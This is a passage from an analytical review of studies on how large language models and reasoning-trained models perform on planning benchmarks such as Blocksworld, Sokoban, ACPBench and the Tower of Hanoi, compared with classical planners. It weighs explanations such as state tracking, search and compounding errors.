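If a model lacks a method, the prompt can supply one. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examined how closely a worked example has to match the task before it helps. It used 261 very easy tasks in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower of 3 to 20 blocks. These tasks require no search, because the model only has to read the order of the blocks from the goal and stack them from the bottom up. The worked examples showed how to build towers of two or three blocks, at different levels of generality.

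| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| No example, plus "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that check each action, usable in any PDDL domain | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a recipe for all Blocksworld tasks | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of a recipe for these tower tasks only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

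A recipe helped a great deal, but general advice about checking actions barely helped. GPT-4 did almost as well with the recipe for all of Blocksworld as with the narrowest prompt, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it, so Stechly and colleagues overstate their result when they write that only the narrowest prompt kept anything near the full improvement. However, when they tested each prompt on the full range of tasks it was meant for, only the narrowest kinds of task showed a meaningful improvement. With every prompt, accuracy also fell sharply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples.

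This fall is the best evidence that the models had not learned the recipe as a general procedure, since a taller tower only requires repeating the same two actions. Another possible explanation is that small errors accumulate over a longer plan. Stechly and colleagues tested this with one-digit arithmetic. Five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, correctly answered all 118 possible single-step problems, but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made up of the same steps. They concluded that accumulated error was not the cause, but this is too strong, because a model that performs a step perfectly in isolation may still make mistakes when it has to find the right step inside a long expression. GPT-4 Turbo could repeat a step many times when it had only one fact to track. It stayed above 90% for up to 30 steps on a simpler task, which asked whether a coin was heads up after a series of people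 had flipped it or left it alone.

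## Reasoning-trained models on planning tasks, 2024–2026

### OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning-trained model, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on the 600 Blocksworld tasks they had used for earlier models. It solved 587, while the best earlier model had solved 376. They also tested it on harder versions, and a longer study the following month added two more domains.

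| Test (no example in the prompt) | Tasks | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plain wording | 600 | 97.8% |
| Blocksworld, Mystery wording | 600 | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld, random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, plain wording, plans of 20 to 40 actions | 110 | 23.6% |
| Logistics, plain | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics, obfuscated | 200 | 52% |
| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7% |

The scores on obfuscated tasks were the main advance, since earlier models had solved almost none of these tasks. A model is unlikely to have retrieved plans written in random strings that researchers had only just generated. Valmeekam and colleagues now called o1 an approximate reasoner rather than an approximate retriever. But familiar names still helped o1 a great deal, since its Blocksworld score was 45 percentage points lower with the Mystery wording.

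The longer tasks had 6 to 20 blocks, and most of those that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 actions. These tasks required more bookkeeping but not more search, since the names were familiar and the usual method still worked. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of reasoning tokens levelled off on longer tasks, and suspected that OpenAI had capped it. If so, the cap caused part of the decline in performance.

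"LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?" tested whether o1-preview could tell when no plan exists, using 100 Blocksworld tasks made impossible by adding one more "x is on y" fact to each goal. The model recognised only 27 of these as unsolvable. It wrote a full plan for 54, none of which could have worked, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. This weakness is surprising because spotting the problem takes no search. The hand can build any physically possible arrangement of blocks, so an impossible goal must contradict itself, for example by placing two blocks directly on the same block. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, o1-preview recognised only 16% of the impossible tasks and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

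The improvement was expensive. Running o1-preview on 100 tasks cost $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on a plain task and 111 seconds on a random-string task. Fast Downward, running on a personal computer, solved all 600 tasks in every version in about a quarter of a second each.

Sokoban was the hardest domain. An agent pushes boxes onto marked squares in a grid but can't pull them, so a bad move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the goal unreachable. No simple procedure solves every puzzle. The test puzzles had at most four boxes, yet o1-preview solved only 7 of 55, and Llama 3.1 405B solved none. Valmeekam and colleagues then connected o1-preview to a program that checked each plan and reported its errors. Within seven rounds, the share of solved Sokoban puzzles rose to 43.6%, and the share of solved long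 Blocksworld tasks rose from 23.6% to 98.2%. The cost of the Blocksworld test rose from $52 to $139. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden, so nobody could tell how the model used the feedback, and some of the gain may have come from having several attempts.

### The competition tasks of Corrêa and colleagues

The best models scored near 100% on PlanBench's small, plain Blocksworld tasks, so these tasks could no longer distinguish them from a classical planner. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test based on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks per domain, 360 in all, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The tasks were in the competition's size range, with between 5 and 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

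Each prompt contained the PDDL domain and task files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. The models had no tools and got one attempt per task. The validator VAL checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues also made an obfuscated copy of each task by replacing all the names with random strings. For comparison, they ran the classical planner LAMA with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and stopped it at its first valid plan.

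This first version of the study, from November 2025, covered three reasoning-trained models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, the 2026 revision, added two planners and four models, including two without reasoning training. The table covers most of these systems and shows how many of the 360 tasks each one solved.

| System | Plain tasks | Obfuscated tasks |
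|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (no reasoning training) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning training) | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Best of the three planners | 234 | 234 |

The two versions support different conclusions. In 2025, the best model matched LAMA on plain tasks and fell well behind it on obfuscated ones. The revision added a planner that beat GPT-5 by 29 tasks, and a model that beat this planner by 11 on plain tasks and came within 3 of it on obfuscated ones. With one attempt per task, the gaps of 11 and 3 could easily be chance, so "rival" seems the right word. The larger differences are not in doubt. GPT-4.1, though a 2025 model, solved no obfuscated tasks.

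Obfuscation also hurt newer models less. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks when they were obfuscated, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, and the two Gemini models each solved about 6% fewer.

### Results by domain

The results are very uneven, which the totals don't show. For the systems in the first version, each cell below gives the number of plain tasks solved out of 45, then the number of obfuscated tasks solved.

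| Domain | What the task involves | LAMA | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 28, 28 | 19, 3 | 21, 28 | 21, 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 18, 18 | 33, 28 | 38, 25 | 38, 33 |
| Floortile | Robots paint a floor pattern | 10, 10 | 5, 0 | 6, 5 | 10, 3 |
| Miconic | A lift takes passengers to their floors | 45, 45 | 27, 14 | 23, 9 | 35, 28 |
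| Rovers | Planetary rovers collect samples, take images and send data | 34, 34 | 9, 5 | 6, 8 | 14, 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21, 21 | 10, 0 | 9, 5 | 15, 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15, 15 | 38, 34 | 30, 39 | 45, 38 |
| Transport | Vehicles deliver packages | 33, 33 | 16, 9 | 22, 27 | 27, 21 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on plain tasks because of two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved a combined 50 more tasks than LAMA. It solved 49 fewer in the other six. Both Childsnack and Spanner can be solved with a simple strategy. In Spanner, each spanner works only once and the agent can't turn back, so the agent should pick up every spanner it passes. LAMA has trouble here because its distance estimates partly ignore that spanners are used up, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts. The models' advantage over LAMA in these domains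 may reflect the weakness of LAMA's estimates more than the models' ability to search.

In Sokoban, where no such recipe exists, GPT-5 solved a third of the plain tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved no obfuscated ones. The gap with LAMA was wider in Rovers, where LAMA solved more than twice as many plain tasks as GPT-5. Sokoban probably requires search, but Rovers may be hard mainly because a solver must keep track of up to 29 rovers and their samples, images and transmissions. LAMA's longest Rovers plan had 1,194 actions. The models can write long plans in at least some domains, since several of their valid plans had more than 500 actions.

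Gemini 2.5 Pro did better without familiar names in four domains, including Blocksworld, where it went from 21 solved tasks to 28. Random variation could account for some of this. Longer reasoning may also have contributed, since the model used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks it solved than on the plain ones. Corrêa and colleagues interpret the increase in tokens as extra effort to make up for the missing meanings. In Blocksworld, the familiar names may have led the model to reason less carefully. The extra tokens could have gone into looking up unfamiliar rules, tracking states or trying alternatives, but the token count doesn't show which.

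### Recognising a domain without its names

Someone who knows Blocksworld well could recognise it from its four actions and the pattern of their preconditions and effects, even with the names replaced by random strings, and then apply the usual method. In that case, obfuscation would not rule out prior knowledge. Corrêa and colleagues checked for this in their revision and found that four of the eight domains were recognisable from their structure.

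Half of the obfuscated domains are therefore a weaker test than they appear. But recognition can't explain all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. The model solved 231 tasks, and the four recognisable domains contain only 180, so at least 51 of its valid plans came from the other domains. It might have produced those plans partly by using general strategies from similar problems, such as delivering one item at a time, but they are still much better evidence of planning from the supplied rules than any score on plainly worded tasks.

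The tests cost about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for DeepSeek-R1. If these totals cover both sets of tasks, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per task, a third of what o1-preview cost a year earlier on much smaller tasks. LAMA ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of GPU memory. A classical planner is still much cheaper for someone who already has the PDDL files.

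### Goebel and Zips on legal and illegal plans

Earlier reasoning-trained models did less well, and their results varied widely by domain. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips tested nine models released up to February 2025 on 93 tasks from five competition domains. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did best among the models, each solving 63.4% of the tasks, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 97.85%. Both models solved every task in Blocksworld and in a lift domain. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks with glasses that it must keep clean, o1 solved 4 of 14 tasks and no other model solved more than one. In Tidybot, where robots clear up a house, no model solved more than one of 19.

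Goebel and Zips also counted how many actions of each plan an agent could carry out before reaching an illegal one, which distinguishes kinds of failure that a success rate does not. In Barman, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking wrote plans of 97 actions on average, but only about 11 were executable because it had broken a rule or lost track of the state early on. In a domain where satellites take images, an average of 23.1 of the 23.6 actions in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans were executable, but it solved only 45% of the tasks. Most of its failed plans must therefore have been legal almost to the end without achieving the goal. Many were probably too short, since Fast Downward's plans averaged 40 actions.

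o1 failed some tasks in this study because it wrongly concluded that they had no solution, whereas its usual mistake on the impossible Blocksworld tasks was to treat them as solvable.

### SokoBench and counting

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes almost all search from Sokoban to test long plans on their own. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the agent at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and each appears in four orientations. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had to write out every move, and an answer counted only if it had exactly the right length.

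All three models became much less accurate when the solution required more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues found that the failed answers mostly went in the right direction but contained the wrong number of moves. This suggests that the models had miscounted the squares, rather than the fundamental constraint on forward planning that the first version of the paper proposed. Such errors compound over a long corridor, and a 2% chance of miscounting at each square would give 60% accuracy at 25 squares and 13% at 100. This simple calculation does not fit every result, since GPT-5-mini had an unexplained peak at around 50 squares. Some answers also failed because the model repeated the same step until it ran out of tokens.

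A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in a PDDL task file, and a classical planner then found the plan using a domain file that people had written and checked. Accuracy improved only slightly. In 320 runs, the task files contained just seven syntax errors, but many described a corridor of the wrong length, which the planner could not correct.

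In the journal version of their paper, Monti and colleagues replaced the abstract's phrase about a fundamental constraint. They now attribute the decline to irreversible errors that accumulate as a model writes its answer. This explanation is better, because the benchmark shows how badly some reasoning-trained models count characters in a drawing and has little to do with choosing actions. A limit of 25 moves also can't be general, because Corrêa and colleagues reported valid plans of more than 500 actions. Their tasks named every object and location, so the models did not have to count squares.

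### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known negative result came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning-trained models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs has to be moved from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs need at least 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved stacking blocks and swapping rows of checkers.

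On every puzzle, each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left in their budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs, but went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing because it is rarer on the web.

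In one condition, the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle contained a complete solution algorithm, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Performance did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size. If the models had failed because they couldn't find a plan, the algorithm should have helped. The remaining problem seems to be execution, that is, the models have trouble keeping track of the discs and of where they are in the procedure. But the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models probably knew it already. The result therefore does not show that execution is also the main difficulty in puzzles with no well-known solution.

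### Replies to the Apple study

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, argued that the failures came from the design of the experiments. Its clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted it as a failure when models didn't solve these versions. This invalidates the River Crossing results for those sizes, but it doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mistakes with three pairs, since that puzzle is solvable.

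Lawsen's second argument is that long answers may exceed a model's token limit. An early draft estimated that this would happen at about 7 discs, but it wrongly assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen's corrected estimate is about 10 tokens per move. At that rate, 8 discs take about 2,550 tokens and a budget of 64,000 is enough for 12 discs, so the limit can't explain a collapse at 8 or 9. Lawsen then argues that models stop before they reach the limit, citing an answer in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the list from getting too long. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, and the study concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

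Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the recursive method. It doesn't contradict Shojaee and colleagues, whose models failed even when given the method. Together, the results suggest that a model can know a complete procedure and still be unable to work through hundreds of its steps itself.

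Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position reached so far. This removed the need for a long answer and should have reduced accumulated tracking errors, but the model still began to fail at about 8 discs. The result makes it less likely that either output length or tracking errors can explain the whole collapse.

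In another version, two copies of the model took turns. They had trouble with as few as four discs, and in most trials they made no illegal moves but shifted discs back and forth without finishing. This is a fairly clear case of following the rules without making progress towards the goal, although the evidence comes from one model with ten trials per size.

The River Crossing results show especially clearly that longer plans are not necessarily harder. On solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across the river with a boat for four people. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but they can be made by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are much shorter but few sequences of crossings work. Measuring difficulty only by the number of moves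 would wrongly rank the 100-pair puzzle as harder than these.

### Limits that newer models have passed

Later models soon passed several of these limits. In 2024, o1-preview rarely solved Blocksworld tasks that needed more than 28 actions, but a year later models were writing valid plans of over 500 actions. o1-preview solved about half of the obfuscated tasks with at most five blocks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 64% of obfuscated tasks from eight domains, most of them far larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair River Crossing puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve. In Sokoban, GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 puzzles with up to 78 boxes, clearly better than o1-preview's 7 of 55 with up to four boxes, but still behind the planner LAMA.

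These studies don't establish whether other limits still hold. None of the later studies repeated the tests on impossible goals or on the Barman or Tidybot domains, and the Tower of Hanoi and SokoBench results come from models released in 2025. The newest model in any of the studies is Gemini 3.1 Pro. A failure by DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5-mini is therefore weak evidence about what the strongest models can do now.

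### What changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

The rise from GPT-4.1's 20 plain tasks to GPT-5's 205 could reflect better tracking, better search, more recipes, or just the extra computation from generating more tokens.

Two comparisons come closer to a controlled experiment. In the first, Goebel and Zips tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on. Turning it on raised the model's overall score from 58.1% to 63.4% and its Blocksworld score from 80% to 100%. This setting changes only how much the model writes before it answers. Both scores come from the same trained model, so the difference between them does not measure what reasoning training added.

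Shojaee and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network but lacks R1's training to write long chains of thought. They gave both the same total number of tokens, which V3 could use for many separate attempts. The reasoning-trained models still did better on medium-sized puzzles, which suggests that computation alone doesn't explain the gain. However, a model that starts afresh each time can't carry a recorded state or a lesson from a failed attempt over to the next one. R1's advantage could therefore have come from better tracking, better search or both, and counting valid plans can't distinguish between these explanations.

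## Separate tests of prediction and planning in the same environments

Tests of prediction can help decide between these explanations. If a model plans badly in a domain but reliably predicts what given actions do there, its world model is probably sound and it must be choosing the wrong actions. If it also predicts badly, those errors may be enough to explain its bad plans.

### State prediction by GPT-4

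In *What's the Plan?*, Eran Hirsch, Guy Uziel and Ateret Anaby-Tavor of IBM tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 in five planning domains. In one test, the model read a start state and a list of actions and had to describe the resulting state. In the other, it read a state and four actions and had to pick the one the rules allowed, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 Turbo did best on average, followed by Llama 3 70B.

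| Domain | GPT-4 Turbo, resulting state | GPT-4 Turbo, allowed action | Llama 3 70B, resulting state | Llama 3 70B, allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 68% | 62% | 36% | 52% |
| Ferry (carry cars between docks) | 90% | 84% | 58% | 74% |
| Grippers (carry balls between rooms) | 86% | 86% | 72% | 72% |
| Depots (transport and stack crates) | 16% | 84% | 8% | 58% |
| Minigrid (cross a grid with locked doors) | 86% | 38% | 20% | 28% |
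| Average | 69% | 71% | 39% | 57% |

These scores are evidence against the idea that models of that generation understood the domains and only failed to plan in them. GPT-4 Turbo did poorly on effects in Depots and on preconditions in Minigrid, which may also mean that it could have one kind of knowledge without the other. But the low Depots score may mostly reflect the length of the answer, since a state description has to get every object right and Depots has many types of object.

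Hirsch and colleagues examined 30 mistakes and found two common kinds. In one, the model added the facts that an action made true but did not remove those it made false, so an object was in two places at once, such as a ball that was both in the robot's grip and in a room. In the other, the model did not apply an action's effect, so a door stayed locked after the agent had unlocked it.

Average success fell by about 80% as sequences grew from one action to seven. Llama 3 matched GPT-4 Turbo after one action but fell further behind with each additional one, so their world models would have looked equal in a test of single actions. Hirsch and colleagues concluded that a program should provide the world model instead of the language model, and they built a planner called SimPlan that works this way.

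### How errors compound

If a model applies each action correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, the probability that it is still right after n actions is pⁿ. The table shows how often a plan would stay free of these errors even if the model always chose the best action.

| Accuracy per action | 16 actions | 50 actions | 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 0.5% | about 0% |
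| 95% | 44% | 8% | about 0% |
| 99% | 85% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 61% |

The longest tasks in PlanBench's main Blocksworld set take 16 actions. A model that correctly predicts the outcomes of 95% of single actions would seem to understand its world, but it would fail more than half of these tasks even with perfect search. Raising its prediction accuracy to 99% would nearly double the share of these tasks it solves. A large improvement in planning between two generations of models could therefore come from a small improvement in prediction.

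If the fall that Hirsch and colleagues measured was relative, each of the six additional actions multiplied the success rate by about 0.76, because 0.76⁶ ≈ 0.2. At that rate, only about 1% of 16-action plans would succeed. The measured fall is an average over seven models, most of them much weaker than GPT-4 Turbo.

The formula is only a rough guide. It overstates the effect of a mistake that concerns a block the plan doesn't involve, or that the model corrects. It understates the effect when one mistake makes the next more likely. It also leaves out the sequences a model has to simulate and reject before it chooses a plan.

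*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates execution with a synthetic task that gives the model both the knowledge and the plan, so it only has to carry out the steps. Failure on this task can't be due to a lack of search. Shojaee and colleagues similarly supplied the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in one condition, but models already knew that algorithm, a problem the synthetic task avoids.

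### ACPBench

*ACPBench*, by Harsha Kokel and colleagues, also at IBM, covers 13 domains and has yes/no and multiple-choice versions of its seven tasks. The questions come from PDDL files, so planning software can compute provably correct answers. Kokel and colleagues tested 22 ordinary models and two versions of OpenAI's o1. The table compares GPT-4o, one of the best ordinary models, with o1-preview. Each prompt included two worked examples. Guessing would score 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on multiple choice.

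| Task | What the model must judge | GPT-4o, yes/no | o1-preview, yes/no | GPT-4o, multiple choice | o1-preview, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Is this action allowed now? | 96.9% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 95.4% |
| Progression | Is this fact true after one action? | 94.6% | 97.7% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| Reachability | Can this fact ever become true? | 79.2% | 86.9% | 76.9% | 86.2% |
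| Action reachability | Can this action ever become possible? | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 85.0% |
| Validation | Does this sequence of actions work? | 61.5% | 90.0% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Justification | Does the plan need this action? | 88.5% | 88.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |
| Landmarks | Must this fact become true in every plan? | 95.4% | 98.5% | 79.2% | 96.2% |
| Average | | 82.0% | 89.6% | 74.6% | 87.3% |

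GPT-4o was usually right about single actions but much less reliable about what could happen over many. The validation scores suggest that this gap reflects difficulty in following long sequences, rather than a sound world model combined with poor planning. The validation task supplies the sequence, so the model has no actions to choose. In the multiple-choice version, the options are that the sequence contains a malformed action, contains a forbidden one, misses the goal or succeeds. Even o1-preview was wrong more than a third of the time.

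The single-action scores are also less impressive than they look. If GPT-4o either worked out the answer to a yes/no question or guessed at random, its 94.6% on progression means that it worked out about 89% of the answers. At 89% per action, it would get every action right in only about 16% of 16-action plans. Each question also concerns one fact, while a planner may need to keep track of many.

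Working out the result of one action takes a single update of the state, but deciding whether a fact can ever become true is, in general, among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory. Because the tasks differ in difficulty by nature, a gap between their scores is weak evidence that they require separate abilities.

o1-preview improved most over GPT-4o on multiple-choice action reachability (32.5 points) and yes/no validation (28.5 points), both of which involve more than one step. It did slightly worse than GPT-4o on yes/no questions about applicability. Longer reasoning may mainly help the model work through sequences, which would explain this pattern.

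Kokel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that o1 made no notable progress on yes/no questions. They compared it with the best score any ordinary model achieved on each task. o1-preview's average lead over those best scores is under three points, but its lead over GPT-4o alone is nearly eight. The comparison was also uneven in its token limits, as they acknowledge. The ordinary models could write at most 1,024 tokens, whereas o1-preview had no such limit and averaged 5,705 on multiple-choice questions.

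### A model that could check plans but not write them

Kokel and colleagues also trained a small model, IBM's Granite 8B, on ACPBench questions from eight domains. On new questions from the same domains, its average score rose from 51% to 96% on yes/no questions and from about 20% to 93% on multiple choice. It answered every yes/no validation question correctly. On five domains not used in training, it scored 81% on yes/no questions and 71% on multiple choice.

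Kokel and colleagues then tested the trained model on PlanBench's plan-writing tasks. Its score rose from 24 to 44 on the 600 Blocksworld tasks and from 14 to 15 on 285 Logistics tasks. These are probably counts of solved tasks, which would mean the trained model wrote valid plans for only about 7% of the Blocksworld tasks. They present the improvement as evidence that the training carried over to planning, but the improvement was small compared with the gains on the questions.

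Compounding errors don't easily explain this gap. After the same correction for guessing, Granite's multiple-choice score on progression implies an accuracy of about 92% per action. At that rate, a quarter of even the longest plans would contain no prediction errors. Granite's training also covered the rules of Blocksworld and Logistics. The gap is the best evidence in these studies for a planning weakness beyond poor prediction. It isn't conclusive, because PlanBench describes the tasks in different words, and a small model may learn to answer a familiar type of question from cues that don't help it write a plan.

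### Open answers in ACPBench Hard

ACPBench Hard, the benchmark's successor, has open-ended questions, so a model can't succeed by eliminating wrong options. It adds an eighth task, predicting the next action, and has 130 questions for each task. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested models on all 1,040 questions under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning before answering, and working as agents that could use files to record the states they had explored.

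The study records which respondent solved which question and, according to its title, presents evidence for two distinct planning abilities. Such data suit the problem better than average scores because researchers can use them to estimate the difficulty of each question and check whether a single ability score per respondent is enough to predict who solves what. But two abilities found this way could equally be, for example, handling short sequences and handling long ones, rather than world modelling and search.

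### SIMMER and stated physical limits

Another approach is to examine the errors in the plans themselves. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked six models to plan 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. The prompt listed the preconditions and effects of every action and stated that the agent could hold only one object at a time. A program then ran each plan and recorded immediate failures, in which an action's preconditions were not met, and latent failures, in which all preconditions were met but the result was spoiled. One example of a latent failure is slicing raw chicken and then cutting salad vegetables on the same unwashed board.

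No model wrote more than 17 plans without a failure. GPT-5.4 broke a precondition in 74 of its plans, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 85. In a typical case, the agent tried to pick up an egg while it was holding a bowl. The models were given the rule, so they must have failed either to track what the agent was holding or to apply the rule.

Two further results suggest that state tracking was a large part of the problem. When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and received the updated state after each action, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan. Some of this drop may have come from the program catching forbidden actions, which let the model try something else. When Lu and colleagues instead told GPT-5.4 to check the current state before each action, with no help from the program, immediate failures fell by 61%.

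Neither measure reduced latent failures, which rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan in the step-by-step version. A prompt to look for safety hazards halved latent failures but had little effect on immediate ones, so the two kinds seem to have different causes. But contamination is also an effect of an action, though the stated preconditions don't cover it, so this difference doesn't separate prediction from planning. The hazard prompt gave unwashed hands and cutting boards as examples, so it may have supplied knowledge as well as prompting the model to use it.

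GPT-5.4's failure-free plans rose from 13 to 54 when the prompt combined the state checks and hazard checks. This increase exaggerates the prompt's effect, because Lu and colleagues also raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high. DeepSeek V3.2, whose settings they didn't change, improved from 1 failure-free plan to 26, so the prompt does seem to help. The baseline results show how models plan with little or no reasoning and are a poor guide to how well they can plan with more.

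SIMMER also provides a check on the compounding formula. GPT-5.4's plans had an average of 1.75 immediate failures each. If those failures were independent, about 17% of the plans would have had none (e⁻¹·⁷⁵ ≈ 0.17), but the actual share was 26%. Failures were concentrated in fewer plans than if they had been independent, perhaps because one mistake led to others or because some recipes were longer.

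SIMMER classifies failures, which can show that a model broke the rules of its environment but not whether it could have predicted the outcome if asked. To test that, researchers would have to stop at the faulty action and ask the model about the current state.

### WorldPrediction

*WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests both abilities in the same multiple-choice format. The questions come from videos of people cooking, assembling furniture and doing repairs. In the world-modelling test, a model sees pictures of a scene before and after an action and picks the clip that shows the action. In the planning test, it picks the correctly ordered sequence of 3 to 10 clips that leads from the first picture to the last. The clips show the same actions in other settings or from other angles than the pictures, to stop models from matching backgrounds.

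The best model scores were 57% on world modelling and 38% on planning, while people solved both tests perfectly. The two tests share a format, so a difference in format doesn't explain the gap, but the planning items involve more steps. Chen and colleagues treat a plan as one long action, and note that a planning item would reduce to a series of world-modelling items if the states in between were visible. The model also never has to come up with a plan. The planning test is therefore better understood as a harder test of world modelling, and the lower score doesn't indicate a separate weakness in planning.

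### AutumnBench and rules that agents must discover

When the prompt supplies the rules, a test can't show whether a model could have learned them from experience. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made agents discover the rules themselves. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including arcade-style games and simulations of growing plants. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results.

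An agent first explores a world without a goal. It can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its initial state. It then takes one of the world's three tests. In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with parts of the grid hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options. In change detection, it acts in a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and has to identify when the change happened. In planning, it receives a target pattern for part of the grid and has to act until that part matches.

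| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Guessing or random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Change detection | 19.8% | no comparable figure |
| Planning | 55.8% | 39.9% |

People did better than the models on all three tests, with an overall human score of 90.2%. This figure is the 80th percentile of about 20 people's attempts at each problem, so it represents a capable, attentive person. Opus 4.6 averaged 39.9%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%, the highest of the five models in the main study. Warrier and colleagues tested nothing newer than Opus 4.6, so later models may do better.

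Opus 4.6 reached 24 of 43 planning goals and predicted 19 of 43 hidden patterns. An agent that pressed keys and clicked at random reached 39.9% of the planning goals within 1,000 steps. If we rescale both scores so that chance is 0 and perfection is 100, Opus 4.6 gets 33 on prediction and 26 on planning, assuming it had about as many steps as the random agent. The raw scores resemble the pattern in the patient KF, who did well on a task that was supposed to depend on one he did badly on, but rescaling reverses their order. With one attempt per problem, the difference is too small to mean much either way.

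Some of the planning tasks in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* can be solved without a correct world model, although the paper's conference summary states that only an agent with one can meet the objectives. The random agent solved nine of the tasks every time. It never solved 13 others, so success on those would be much better evidence of a correct world model.

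Warrier and colleagues also built an agent that had direct access to the program running each world. It planned by simulating sequences of up to ten actions and looking for one that reached the goal. It still did significantly worse than people on all three tests. Even perfect knowledge of the rules is therefore not enough for planning without an adequate search. It is also not enough for the prediction test, because in a world with random events, for example, the agent also has to infer what happened in the hidden parts of the grid.

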